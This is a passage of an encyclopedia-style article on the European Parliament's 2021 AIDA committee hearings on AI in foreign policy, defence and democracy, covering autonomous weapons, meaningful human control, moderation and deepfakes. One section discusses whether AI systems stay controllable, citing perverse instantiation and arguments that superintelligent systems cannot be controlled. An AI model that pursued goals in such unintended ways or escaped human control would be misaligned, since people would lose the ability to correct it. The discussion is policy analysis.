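# The European Parliament's AIDA Committee hearings on AI, democracy, foreign policy and security

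## The committee and the political setting of its hearings

In March and April 2021 the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) held two public hearings on what artificial intelligence (AI) could mean for foreign policy, defence and democratic politics. It held the first on the afternoons of 1 and 4 March with the foreign affairs committee (AFET) and that committee's subcommittee on security and defence (SEDE). It held the second on 15 April with INGE, another temporary committee, which was studying foreign interference in European democracies. The speakers in March included officials from the United Nations, NATO and the European Commission, a member of the US Congress and an adviser to an NGO that campaigns on weapons.

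No decisions were made at either hearing, and they matter mostly because of when they happened and who took part. The Commission, the EU's executive, presented its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021 (IEU Monitoring), six days after the April hearing. AIDA's chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law. The other, Brando Benifei, was among the members who questioned the defence panel on 4 March. Two of the six case studies in AIDA's final report (European Parliament, 2022) cover the hearings' themes, one on external policy and security and the other on the future of democracy. It is harder to establish whether any particular argument from a witness made it into the report.

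### A committee without legislative power

The European Parliament's standing committees do most of its work on draft laws, and special committees are temporary additions to them. Under the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2020), the full chamber can create a special committee at any time, on a proposal from the Conference of Presidents, which brings together the Parliament's President and the leaders of its political groups. The same decision sets the committee's task, size and lifespan, which is at most twelve months unless Parliament extends it. A special committee may not deliver opinions to other committees, which is the usual way for a committee to influence work led by another. It also cannot adopt legislative texts, according to the European Parliament's press release on the June 2020 votes, *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*.

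AIDA was left to hear experts, commission studies, travel, and write an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without a legislative proposal before it. Under the current rules of the European Parliament (2025), a committee needs the permission of the Conference of Presidents to start such a report. If the full chamber adopts the report, it becomes a resolution, a statement of Parliament's political position that binds neither the Commission nor the member states.

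The political groups fought over these powers, even though they were limited. In early 2020 the three largest groups (the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D and the liberal Renew Europe) were negotiating a package of special committees whose chairs they would share out. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* describes how the talks stalled over AI, particularly the committee's title. S&D wanted the committee to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted it to cover digital affairs more broadly. The title "Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age" looks like the compromise, and Renew got the chair.

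Parliament approved the committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*, AIDA had three tasks: to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy across many sectors, to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and what it adds to business value and growth, and to analyse the strategies of countries outside the EU. It was to use this work to draw up common medium- and long-term objectives and the main steps towards them.

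The summary of AIDA's mandate lists defence among the sectors to be studied, but covers foreign policy only through other countries' strategies. It does not mention elections or public debate, which fell to INGE, the committee responsible for examining breaches of electoral rules and possible action on social media platforms. This partly explains why AIDA held these hearings with partners, though it was also in the habit of sharing hearings. Farming was clearly within its mandate, yet AIDA held its June 2021 hearing on the subject jointly with the agriculture committee, as the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* records.

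The 33 members first met on 23 September 2020 and elected Tudorache by acclamation. That day he named "AI diplomacy" as one of the committee's opportunities, alongside citizens' rights and economic prosperity, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. The interest fits his other seats. A profile by TUM IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, lists him as a member of AFET, SEDE and Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and negotiates its wording with the other groups. AIDA's twelve-month mandate was due to end in September 2021, but on 9 March that year, five days after the defence panel, Parliament announced a six-month extension. Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported the same extension for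 INGE. AIDA's mandate ended on 23 March 2022.

### How a hearing ran, and what its working paper is worth

The minutes of the March hearing, the European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l'IA* (2021), record that five experts shared 25 minutes for opening statements on 1 March and six shared 30 minutes on 4 March, or about five minutes each. Members then had the floor for more than an hour each day. Twelve members spoke on the first day and fifteen on the second, from across the political groups. Many people took part remotely, and Robin Kelly, the congresswoman on the first panel, had to leave about half an hour into the questions.

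A witness could state a position in five minutes but had far too little time to defend it with evidence. Several witnesses also represented institutions that were promoting their own proposals, so the testimony is best read as a record of what those institutions wanted Parliament to hear.

AIDA then published a working paper on the hearing. The one for March, the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'The External Policy Dimensions of AI'* (2021), gives each of the eleven speakers a paragraph under the heading "key takeaways", followed by statements from the political groups. The summary is loose in places and does not separate each witness's opening statement from their answers to questions. The paragraph on Pieter Elands, a Dutch researcher on unmanned systems, opens with a firm claim about when a ban on autonomous weapons is possible, but the wording does not make clear whether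 the claim came from Elands or the drafters.

European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI* quotes the committee's chair, Tudorache, as calling interoperability with NATO and allies, meaning the ability of their forces and systems to work together, crucially important for cybersecurity and defence. The working paper prints nearly the same statement but leaves out the sentence on interoperability.

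Fuller records of the meetings exist as video and verbatim reports. Marcus Scheuren of the committee's secretariat compiled links to both in a list that accompanied the talk *Global challenges of AI, a perspective from AIDA*. A working paper is decent evidence of which subjects a witness raised, but a poor source for their exact words. It also does not represent Parliament's position, since the full chamber never voted on it.

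### The situation in early 2021

Joe Biden had become US president in January 2021, and several bodies on both sides of the Atlantic had prepared proposals for the new administration or for each other. The one with the most political weight came from the European Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, who published a joint plan, "A new EU-US agenda for global change", on 2 December 2020. Trade and technology formed one of its four areas, and under that heading the plan recommended a transatlantic AI agreement. According to the working paper, the agreement was meant to bring the two sides' rules closer together and offer a blueprint for AI standards worldwide. EU heads of government discussed relations with the United States on 10 and 11 December and said they were ready for talks on these priorities.

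In November 2020 the Republican majority on the US Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations issued a report subtitled "A Concrete Agenda for Transatlantic Cooperation on China". The report favoured joint EU-US influence over technical standards and gave the danger of falling behind China in AI as a main reason. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert body that advised Congress and the President, approached the subject from a defence perspective. It proposed a Strategic Dialogue for Emerging Technologies between the United States and the EU. The NSCAI issued its final report before AIDA's working paper appeared.

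All three proposals called for more cooperation, but they did not quite amount to one programme. The Commission's plan was about common rules, and the kind it had in mind would bind American companies selling in Europe as much as Chinese ones. The Senate majority saw cooperation as a way for allies to compete with a rival. A European politician could support the Commission's plan but be wary of the Senate majority's, particularly if their country traded heavily with China. In his summing-up in March, Tudorache emphasised what the proposals had in common, the values that the EU and the United States share, which was probably the least contentious choice.

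Meanwhile, the EU was preparing its own AI legislation. The Commission had set out its approach in a 2020 white paper on AI, one of the four documents that Parliament's decision gave AIDA as its starting point. The Commission was not expected to publish the text of the law until the spring, so witnesses at both hearings could discuss only the law's general design.

The relevant files for the April hearing were different again. A notice of the event, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, lists the European Democracy Action Plan of December 2020, which dealt with elections, media freedom and disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive). It also lists the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two proposals for regulating online platforms. Members therefore already had legal texts to consider on platforms, unlike on AI.

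### Strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty

Two phrases were in the background of all these debates. Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act on its own interests without depending on others for what is critical. The phrase came into EU use through defence. EU leaders applied it to the defence industry in 2013, and the EU's Global Strategy of 2016 made it a general ambition of foreign and security policy. The question then was whether Europeans could run a military operation if the United States stayed out. Trade officials later adapted the phrase to "open strategic autonomy", which combines the same aim with a commitment to trade and partnership. This was the theme of the Commission's trade policy review of February 2021. EU industry ministers had a version of it on their agenda for 25 February, four days before AIDA's first panel.

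Technological sovereignty is the narrower idea of control over the technologies a state or union depends on. Ursula von der Leyen made it one of her aims when she became Commission President in 2019.

Cloud computing shows what the two ideas mean for AI. A hospital group that wants to train a model on its patients' scans will usually rent computing power. If it rents from an American company, the service depends on that company's prices and decisions and on American law, which can oblige US providers to hand over data even when they store it abroad. A serious enough dispute between the US and the EU might also put access at risk. The obvious remedy is to use a European provider. The French provider OVHcloud presented itself to AIDA at a workshop on 18 June 2021. Its entry in the programme for the European Parliament's *AI Industry showcase* (2021) advertised "full data sovereignty" for customers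 and described a business that designs its own servers and runs its own data centres.

That is a sales description. According to the same entry, OVHcloud's AI service ran on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training models. American companies design nearly all the GPUs that data centres use for this, and factories in East Asia, mainly in Taiwan, make them. A European cloud gives its customers control over where their data is stored and whose courts can demand it, but it does not reduce the dependence on foreign chips.

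The practical argument is about how much of the technology has to be European. Under a strict view of sovereignty, Europe needs its own chips and clouds, at enormous cost, while a looser view of autonomy requires only several suppliers in friendly countries, so that no single one can apply pressure. A transatlantic AI agreement fits well with the looser view but badly with the strict one. In the final plenary debate in May 2022, Voss bluntly expressed the fear behind both views, warning that Europe could sink to the status of "digital colonies", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

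### The sequence of events

AIDA returned to these themes several times after April 2021. On 23 April it met Parliament's US delegation to discuss transatlantic cooperation on quantum computing. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 23 avril 2021* (2021) lists speakers from IBM, the Commission, two German research institutes and the French start-up Pasqal. The June workshop was only partly on topic, as its programme included OVHcloud but also a supplier of defence systems and a company that filters online hate speech.

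On 30 September, one day after the first meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a new forum for officials from both sides, AIDA members debated international cooperation. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation* noted differences between the political groups. Six members visited Washington in the first days of November, as reported in Agence Europe's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human centric regulation*. Voss's first draft of the final report, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November, during the visit. The following Monday, about 46 members of national parliaments from 23 countries joined nine members of the European Parliament (MEPs) for an exchange on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AIDA* page on the meeting.

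| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Joint hearing with AFET, first panel | AI diplomacy and governance |
| 4 March 2021 | Joint hearing with SEDE, second panel | AI, cybersecurity and defence |
| 15 April 2021 | Joint hearing with INGE | AI, elections, political participation and disinformation |
| 23 April 2021 | Joint meeting with Parliament's US delegation | Transatlantic cooperation on quantum computing |
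| 18 June 2021 | Workshop with companies and a foundation | Industry showcase, including cloud services, defence and content moderation |
| 30 September 2021 | Committee debate | AI, data strategy and international cooperation |
| 1 to 4 November 2021 | Visit of six members to Washington | AI rules and the TTC |
| 8 November 2021 | Meeting with national parliaments | AI and the EU's digital plans for the decade |
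| 22 March 2022 | Committee vote | Adoption of AIDA's final report |
| 3 May 2022 | Plenary vote | Adoption of Parliament's resolution on AI in a digital age |

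## The March 2021 hearing on AI diplomacy and defence

### Five accounts of how rules spread

The 1 March panel had "Towards Regulatory Convergence?" in its title. The EU had no AI law yet, so the five speakers mostly described how rules, or the ability to apply them, might spread from one country to another.

Kristin de Peyron, of the EU's diplomatic service, was the most ambitious speaker. According to the European Parliament's working paper on the hearing, she thought the EU could use the appeal of its single market to shape AI norms worldwide. As with data protection, a foreign company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it may apply them everywhere if that costs less than making two versions of a product. De Peyron also wanted active cooperation with other regulators, above all the United States, which requires their consent, unlike setting rules for the single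 market. The two methods can conflict, because a government has less reason to negotiate over EU rules that its companies must follow anyway.

The EU market also has less influence where a company can cheaply switch a feature off for European users, and it has hardly any over weapons. An army outside Europe that buys targeting software has no reason to care what the EU requires of products sold in Europe.

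Irakli Beridze headed the Centre for AI and Robotics, which UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, opened in The Hague in 2017. The centre works through soft law, guidance that no court enforces. It writes toolkits for police forces that use AI, trains officials and holds a yearly meeting with Interpol, where police, companies, academics and civil society discuss principles such as fairness and explainability. Such guidance reaches countries that would never sign a treaty, but police forces can ignore it without penalty.

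Of all the testimony at the hearing, Beridze's is the easiest to trace in Parliament's 2022 resolution. Paragraph 272 suggests that the EU take part in UNICRI's soft-law work, and it describes the partnership with Interpol in almost the same words as the working paper, down to the list of participants. Whoever drafted one text evidently had the other at hand. The recommendation to join UNICRI's work was also easy to accept, because it cost little and no political group had much reason to oppose it.

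Bruno Sportisse, head of the French computing institute INRIA, was more concerned with whether Europe could apply its own rules. INRIA's Regalia project was building software to test the algorithms of digital platforms for bias and for "disloyalty", roughly a platform's failure to treat users as it claims to. Without such tools, regulators have to rely on what platforms tell them about their algorithms. Sportisse also pointed to European gaps in digital skills, education and research funding.

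Agostinho Almeida, who ran a Colombian centre affiliated with the World Economic Forum, described projects on the use of data and AI in Latin America's public sector, including guidelines for public procurement. A government can use procurement to influence AI before it has passed any AI law, by writing conditions into its contracts. The committee was focused mainly on the United States and China, and Almeida's account showed that other regions also had plans for AI.

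US Representative Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, had worked with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on priorities for a national AI strategy. Congress had since enacted several of them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Her main worry was bias, and she told members that AI systems misclassify older people, people with darker skin and women most often, frequently unintentionally and because of poor data. She said that companies could not avoid all regulation by warning that it would stifle innovation, and that conduct that is illegal elsewhere is also illegal when an algorithm carries it out.

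That principle is narrower than what the Commission was preparing. Discrimination law usually applies after someone can show they have been harmed, whereas the Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems to meet requirements before selling them. Kelly spoke favourably of regulation, but the working paper mentions no American bill comparable to the European one.

### NATO, the Commission and the American commission

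Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary general, opened the panel of 4 March with a speech that NATO published as delivered (Geoană, 2021, *Opening remarks*). He argued mainly that the alliance must adopt new technology quickly or lose its advantage, because private companies now lead the development of much of the technology that matters to armed forces, often for civilian customers. He called AI the priority among new technologies and expected it to speed up intelligence analysis. He also warned that adversaries acquire Western technology by legal as well as illegal means.

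Geoană too wanted a common framework for responsible use. He argued on practical grounds that AI cannot be effective until allies trust each other and the public trusts them. He did not mention autonomous weapons, although three of the other five speakers focused almost entirely on them. In October 2021, NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use. The principles are policy commitments and are not backed by a treaty.

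Gilman Louie, an NSCAI commissioner, repeated the commission's proposal for a transatlantic dialogue on emerging technologies and recommended a wider coalition of democracies. He expected the dialogue to produce agreement on ethics, but the NSCAI and Parliament disagreed about autonomous weapons. The NSCAI's final report, published three days earlier, opposed a global ban, partly because the commissioners doubted that Russia and China would comply. Parliament had called for a ban in 2018 and again in January 2021. Europeans were also divided among themselves. The second call was part of a broader resolution on military and public-sector AI, which passed by only 364 votes to 274, according to Silicon Republic.

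François Arbault, the Commission's director for defence industry, told members that the coming AI law would not cover military uses because its legal basis did not allow it. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission was relying mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the single market. Defence remains largely with the member states. Arbault listed what the law would probably require of high-risk civilian systems: good training data, record-keeping, information on performance, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements could apply to software that ranks job applicants, for example, but not to software that ranks military targets. For military systems, he pointed to the European Defence Fund, whose projects must comply with international law.

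### Three positions on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, published in Ethik und Militär, explains that a person launches or activates the weapon, and information from its surroundings then triggers the strike. Most participants in the debate want people to keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons. Article 36, a British NGO, introduced that phrase in 2013, and governments have argued about what it means ever since.

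Pieter Elands managed the unmanned-systems programme at TNO, a research institute that works for the Dutch defence ministry. He held that autonomous systems stay within limits set by people because of an "orthogonality principle". The working paper adds that states cannot fully prohibit weapons lacking meaningful human control until they agree on what the term means. That claim may not have been his own, but it fits his published views. In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems* (2019), Elands, Huizing and colleagues complained that nobody agreed on what "autonomy" meant, which made it hard to know what to ban.

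Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 wanted states to start on a treaty anyway. *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons* (Minor, 2021) proposes prohibiting systems that nobody can control and autonomous systems that target people. States would have positive duties to maintain control over all other autonomous weapons. The proposal combines prohibitions with duties because autonomy depends on how a system is configured and used, so a list of forbidden devices would miss much of the problem. The campaign to which Article 36 belongs, Stop Killer Robots (2020), had outlined a treaty with the same structure a year earlier. That treaty would cover every weapon that applies force based on sensor data, but restrict only some of them.

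Minor also thought a treaty would be worthwhile even if some states did not join, because it would set a standard that could influence practice and later agreements. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are precedents, as the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify, because an inspector can recognise a landmine but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires human permission to fire. The landmine treaty has also weakened, as five EU members that border Russia have since left it.

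Anja Dahlmann led the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group based in Berlin. She named two minimum conditions for meaningful human control: the operator must understand the situation and must have options to intervene. The working paper presents her "Treaty Plus" approach as an alternative to a treaty, which is confusing given the name. Her later slides, *The Debate on a Regulation of AWS* (Dahlmann 2024), are clearer. They put general rules into hard law, which binds states, and specifications into soft law, which states can revise as technology changes. On that reading, she was closer to Minor than the working paper suggests.

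The three disagreed mainly about the order of work. Elands wanted a definition before a prohibition, while Minor expected the negotiations to produce the definition. Dahlmann's two conditions would let states begin with a rough definition and refine it later. This seems the most practical course if the states developing these weapons want a definition at all, but Minor suspected that many of them would prefer to develop the weapons before agreeing on one.

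### Does the orthogonality principle secure control?

Two axes are orthogonal when a point can move along one without moving along the other. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for his thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis was a warning, because it implies that a machine will not become benevolent simply by becoming more intelligent. Aliman, Kester and colleagues turned it into a design rule in their 2019 paper *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*. They treated a system's problem-solving ability and its ethical aims as separate axes, with different people responsible for each. Leon Kester, who works at TNO, also co-wrote the military article with Elands.

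In that article, the legislature first writes society's ethical and legal values into a mathematical "goal function". The government and the military authorities add strategic goals and rules of engagement, and the commander turns all this into a goal function for the mission, with a weight for each aim. The machine may never alter the function. It estimates the state of the world, predicts the outcome of each possible action and picks the action that scores best. It explains its choice to the commander, who can approve or veto it, and the commander or an operator can abort the mission later.

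One advantage of the scheme is that outsiders could inspect a published ethical goal function, which they cannot do with a commander's intuition. Elands and colleagues also point out that human control is already inconsistent in ordinary operations, where software estimates collateral damage and many people share responsibility. A fair test would compare their system with this practice rather than with an ideal commander.

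But a machine can follow its goals and still hit the wrong target. Suppose the function gives +10 for destroying a radar and −100 for hitting a house, and the machine estimates a 90% chance that the object ahead is a radar and a 10% chance that it is a house. The expected score of an attack is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the machine holds fire. If a misleading sensor reading raises the estimated chance of a radar to 95%, the score becomes 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and the machine attacks even though its goals have not changed. It could instead judge each action by its worst outcome, another method the article mentions, but then it would hold fire both times and be of little use as a weapon.

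Writing down the goals is also hard. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) identifies the problem as "perverse instantiation", where a system meets the stated goal in a way nobody intended. One example, taken from Bostrom, is a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by paralysing their facial muscles. Aliman and Kester propose a remedy but concede that people can only approximate an ethical goal function, because nobody can rate every possible future in advance.

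The separation depends on how engineers build the system. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on an AI forum, describes planners in which the model of the world, the planning method and the reward are separate parts, so an engineer can replace one without changing the others. Many learned systems are not so clearly divided. In model-free reinforcement learning, reward shapes behaviour directly during training, and afterwards there may be no separate list of goals to inspect or replace. Roman Yampolskiy, who also co-wrote the orthogonality paper, became even more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that controlling a system requires a model of it, and that people cannot model a superintelligent one. His argument has little bearing on a small drone, but it is a reason not to treat orthogonality as a general guarantee.

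The TNO scheme also makes anyone who intervenes against a plan derived from the goal function accountable for doing so, and they may have to justify it to the judicial authorities. An officer who doubts a target and has ten seconds to decide would therefore have a personal reason to let the machine proceed.

TNO's researchers acknowledged in the 2019 article that its claims still needed validation. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, still treated putting human control into practice as work to be done and warned that serious downsides of military AI can be hard to predict. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* reports a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. This is progress, but a laboratory test does not show whether control holds when an enemy jams the signal. Orthogonality is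 a sensible principle for deciding who sets a weapon's goals. The working paper's summary concludes that the weapon therefore remains controllable, but the principle does not establish this.

### A munition that loses its radio link

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds or receives a target, then dives into it. If an operator sends one to destroy air-defence radars and jamming cuts the radio link before it finds any, its makers could have programmed it to return or crash harmlessly, to attack only a target the operator had already approved, or to keep searching and select a target without the operator's approval.

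Under Elands's scheme, the goal function still governs the munition after the signal is lost, so in a sense human control continues. But humans can no longer use their veto or abort the mission. They can only exercise control before launch, and that control is only as good as the commander's forecast of what the munition will meet. The 2019 article partly addresses this problem by allowing some hard-coded rules as "red lines", and "no new targets without a link" could be one.

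Minor's treaty would ban the munition outright if it targeted people. One that targets radars would be allowed only if its users could keep adequate control, and tight limits on the area and flight time might be enough. Dahlmann's conditions are stricter here. A munition that picks a new target after losing its link fails both, because the operator can no longer see the situation or intervene. iPRAW did not oppose autonomy as such. In a statement to the UN, it argued that new technology can give operators more frequent updates and more timely ways to intervene. Those benefits require a working link, however.

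Armies want this kind of autonomy largely because jamming can cut a weapon's link to its operator. A rule that every munition must abort its attack when the signal fails would give any enemy with a good jammer an easy defence, and this is probably the strongest military argument against Dahlmann's standard. A UN report published the same month, quoted by the Geneva security institute GCSP (2022), described weapons in Libya that were programmed to attack without a data connection. The report did not establish that any of them had killed a person while operating autonomously.

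### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The European Defence Fund provides nearly €8 billion of EU money for military research and development from 2021 to 2027. Its rules were still in draft at the time of the hearing. Article 10(6) bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. Defensive countermeasures and early-warning systems remain eligible.

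Minor welcomed the exclusion but saw two ways to read it narrowly. It could cover only weapons that attack people, leaving out uncontrollable ones that attack vehicles or buildings. The word "possibility" could also allow any weapon that someone could control, regardless of how its users were likely to employ it. Read narrowly, the exclusion could still let the Fund pay for the radar-hunting munition, because its official target is a machine, even if a crew is inside, and its radio link makes control possible until the link fails.

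She suggested interpreting the article in line with Parliament's 2018 definition, which was based on the absence of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. She also asked for a process for outside experts to comment on public proposals. With more openness, the Fund's decisions might have provided practical examples of what counts as control, which the UN talks lacked.

### What reached the 2022 resolution

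The European Parliament (2022) kept the military paragraphs of AIDA's report in the resolution it adopted in plenary. Paragraph 51 warns that badly controlled AI in command centres or missile sites could escalate a conflict automatically. Paragraph 52 calls AI a "game changer" in military operations, the term the working paper uses in its passage on Elands, but adds that AI could lower the threshold for using force. It also rejects the idea that machines can make human-like judgements about distinction, proportionality and precaution, the legal principles that protect civilians in war. Paragraph 53 repeats Parliament's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and states that they are already in use.

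The recommendations are in paragraphs 287 to 293. Parliament wanted strict human control over all military AI, a joint position among EU governments on autonomous weapons, and negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous ones. It asked for closer work with NATO on cyber defence and urged NATO members to support international rules on military AI. It also insisted on keeping purely military uses separate from civilian ones, which matched Arbault's account of the coming law.

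These paragraphs include some of what Minor and Dahlmann each asked for, but Parliament had held most of these positions before either spoke. The January 2021 resolution, for instance, already contained the joint position. Minor's specific warning made no difference, as paragraph 291 simply welcomes Article 10(6). The paragraphs also omit her proposed ban on weapons that target people.

The text is weakest on human control. Paragraph 292 requires that humans "remain in the loop" for all lethal AI weapons, but paragraph 57 acknowledges that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. Elands and colleagues had criticised this wording in 2019 because it suggests one person in one loop, when real control involves many people at different stages. Parliament never explained what its rule would mean for a munition operating without a signal.

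### Where the issue stood in late 2026

The AI Act of 2024 took the same position as Arbault. Article 2(3) exempts systems that ministries or private companies market or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A military system used for civilian purposes falls under the Act. According to the preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force, which leaves the question to the UN.

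Progress there has been slow. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one state can block a decision. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records that the convention's expert group finished its 2020–2021 work without an agreed report. Support for a treaty has since grown. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted more than 120 states in favour of negotiating one, though they had no mandate to begin. Schwarz and Dorsey report that 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution in November 2025 that drew attention to the dangers of these weapons. They think a binding instrument is possible even if some states resist.

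A commentary in Computer Weekly argues the opposite, that the major military powers will stay out and so a treaty may not change how the technology spreads. It quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN forum that human control was not Russia's main priority. Minor anticipated this objection in 2021, and her reply is still reasonable, but limited. A treaty without those powers could restrain its members and their suppliers, but it would do little about weapons in a war that Russia is fighting. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* sets out the options for states in a UN vote: continue the preparatory talks, start negotiating a treaty, or abandon the effort.

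The definition that Elands wanted is also still missing. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, found a wide range of seemingly diverging interpretations of the term, and Parliament returned to the subject with a workshop on human control in July 2026. Meanwhile, armed forces are using the weapons. ICRC (2026) reports that they have mostly used them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but that the limits on locations and targets are loosening.

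## The April 2021 hearing on AI and democracy

Six weeks after the defence panel, Tudorache opened AIDA's joint hearing with INGE with a four-part programme, quoted in the European Parliament's press release *MEPs discuss the impact of AI and tech developments on democracy* (2021). He said the EU should rule out undemocratic uses of AI at home, such as mass surveillance and social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens' conduct. It should also build an alliance of "digital democracies" to set rules for the world, and protect itself through cybersecurity, education against disinformation and new defensive tools. Finally, it should recognise that AI-powered attacks on democracy can do more damage than conventional ones, and reflect this in its defence policy and its work with NATO.

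Tudorache gave no example of such an attack in his statement, and the comparison applies only to an outside enemy. NATO can respond to a hostile state, but it has no role in dealing with a party leader who misleads their own voters. Two of the seven experts told members that afternoon that most of the problem was domestic.

### Abuse online and what platforms know

The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and the Future of Democracy’* (2021) reports that Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argued that disinformation appeals to people more through emotion and political loyalty than through belief in the facts. If she is right, fact-checking has limited value. Someone who shares a false story about a rival party to express how they feel may never have asked whether it was true, so a correction gives them little reason to stop. She also wanted members to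 distinguish polarisation from radicalisation, since a democracy has to leave room for sharp disagreement.

Yannis Theocharis, a professor of digital governance in Munich, presented research on the abuse of politicians on Twitter. Politicians of every party received abuse, but well-known women with large followings tended to get more than men, and some of it attacked them specifically as women. He also credited social media with helping new movements form and put their concerns on the political agenda.

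AI could reduce the abuse in three ways. For automated moderation, people label a large number of posts as abusive or acceptable, and a model learns to predict the label. The platform then removes or hides new posts that score above a chosen threshold, or sends them to a human reviewer. Automated counter-speech leaves the post up and publishes a reply that challenges it. Nudging prompts users to reconsider their wording before they post. It interferes least with free speech because they can still post the insult.

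All of these tools need a definition of abuse, and definitions differ between countries and platforms. Germany, for example, criminalises Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States. Ordinary rudeness is even harder to classify. If a post tells a minister that she is a disgrace and should resign, a model trained by labellers who count every insult as incivility will flag it, but one trained by labellers who look only for attacks on her sex will not. A broad definition would shield powerful people from criticism, while a narrow one would miss abuse that avoids the obvious words.

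Platforms may also have little incentive to use such tools well. Divisive language often brings more engagement and followers, and platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers. This conflict of interest is probably weaker than the working paper suggests, since many advertisers do not want to appear next to abuse. It is still a good reason not to let platforms alone choose the threshold.

Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, thought platforms removed false stories too late. They typically act after a story has gone viral and distorted the news, often to the benefit of accounts that have spread false stories before. She cited the recent claim that frozen wind turbines had caused the Texas power cuts of February 2021. She wanted governments to apply existing consumer protection and harassment laws online, along with AI tools, training and public oversight.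 Consumer law works against a company that sells a fake cure, but it is poorly suited to political claims like the one about the turbines, which the governor of Texas helped to spread.

Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, compared platforms with doctors, lawyers and bankers, who know a lot about their clients and in return have a duty to act in their interests. Raskin argued that Google, Facebook and Twitter now know more about a person's identity and past decisions than these professionals do. He said the companies can gather the data without breaking privacy rules and use it to predict behaviour in ways that users do not understand.

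The comparison is a good argument for giving platforms similar duties. It is weaker as evidence of a threat to democracy, because predicting what someone will click is much easier than changing how they vote, and the working paper offers no evidence about effects on voting. Raskin proposed ranking content so that people see the other side of a debate without distortion. That may not persuade anyone if Jaume-Palasí is right about loyalty, but it could still correct false ideas about their opponents.

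### Fourteen thousand deepfakes and four billion

Anna Bulakh spoke on synthetic media, which are images, sound and video that software has generated or altered. According to the working paper's passage on her, an estimated 14,000 deepfake videos were in circulation in 2019, and about 4 billion by 2020.

The number for 2019 almost certainly comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace. Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice the 7,964 it had found in December 2018. Pornography made up 96% of the 2019 total, with 13,254 videos on dedicated deepfake pornography sites and 802 on mainstream pornography sites. The other 622 included satire, film clips and politics. The search covered only English-language sources, so the true total was higher.

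The later number counts all videos made with a single app, whether or not anyone found them on a public website. In her own version of the speech, *How to make synthetic media ecosystem a safe space*, Bulakh (2021) wrote that people had made more than 3 billion videos in 14 months with Reface, which uses one selfie to put a user's face into a clip. She was Reface's policy adviser, which neither the working paper nor the minutes mention. With 100 million installations, 3 billion videos is about 30 per user. Many were presumably jokes for friends, so the total is not comparable with the earlier figure.

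The smaller discrepancy, between 3 and 4 billion, may have arisen because Bulakh used a different figure at the hearing than in her text, which appeared a month later. She also wrote that the most common harmful deepfakes were probably pornographic rather than political, a point missing from the working paper.

Bulakh wanted software to record in each video's metadata who made it, what they changed and how. Platforms would label altered content, and companies would build moderation into their tools. The metadata would help honest creators prove where their work came from, and fact-checkers could use it too. It would do less against a determined liar, who could use a tool that adds no metadata or film the screen.

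### How little is 0.15 percent?

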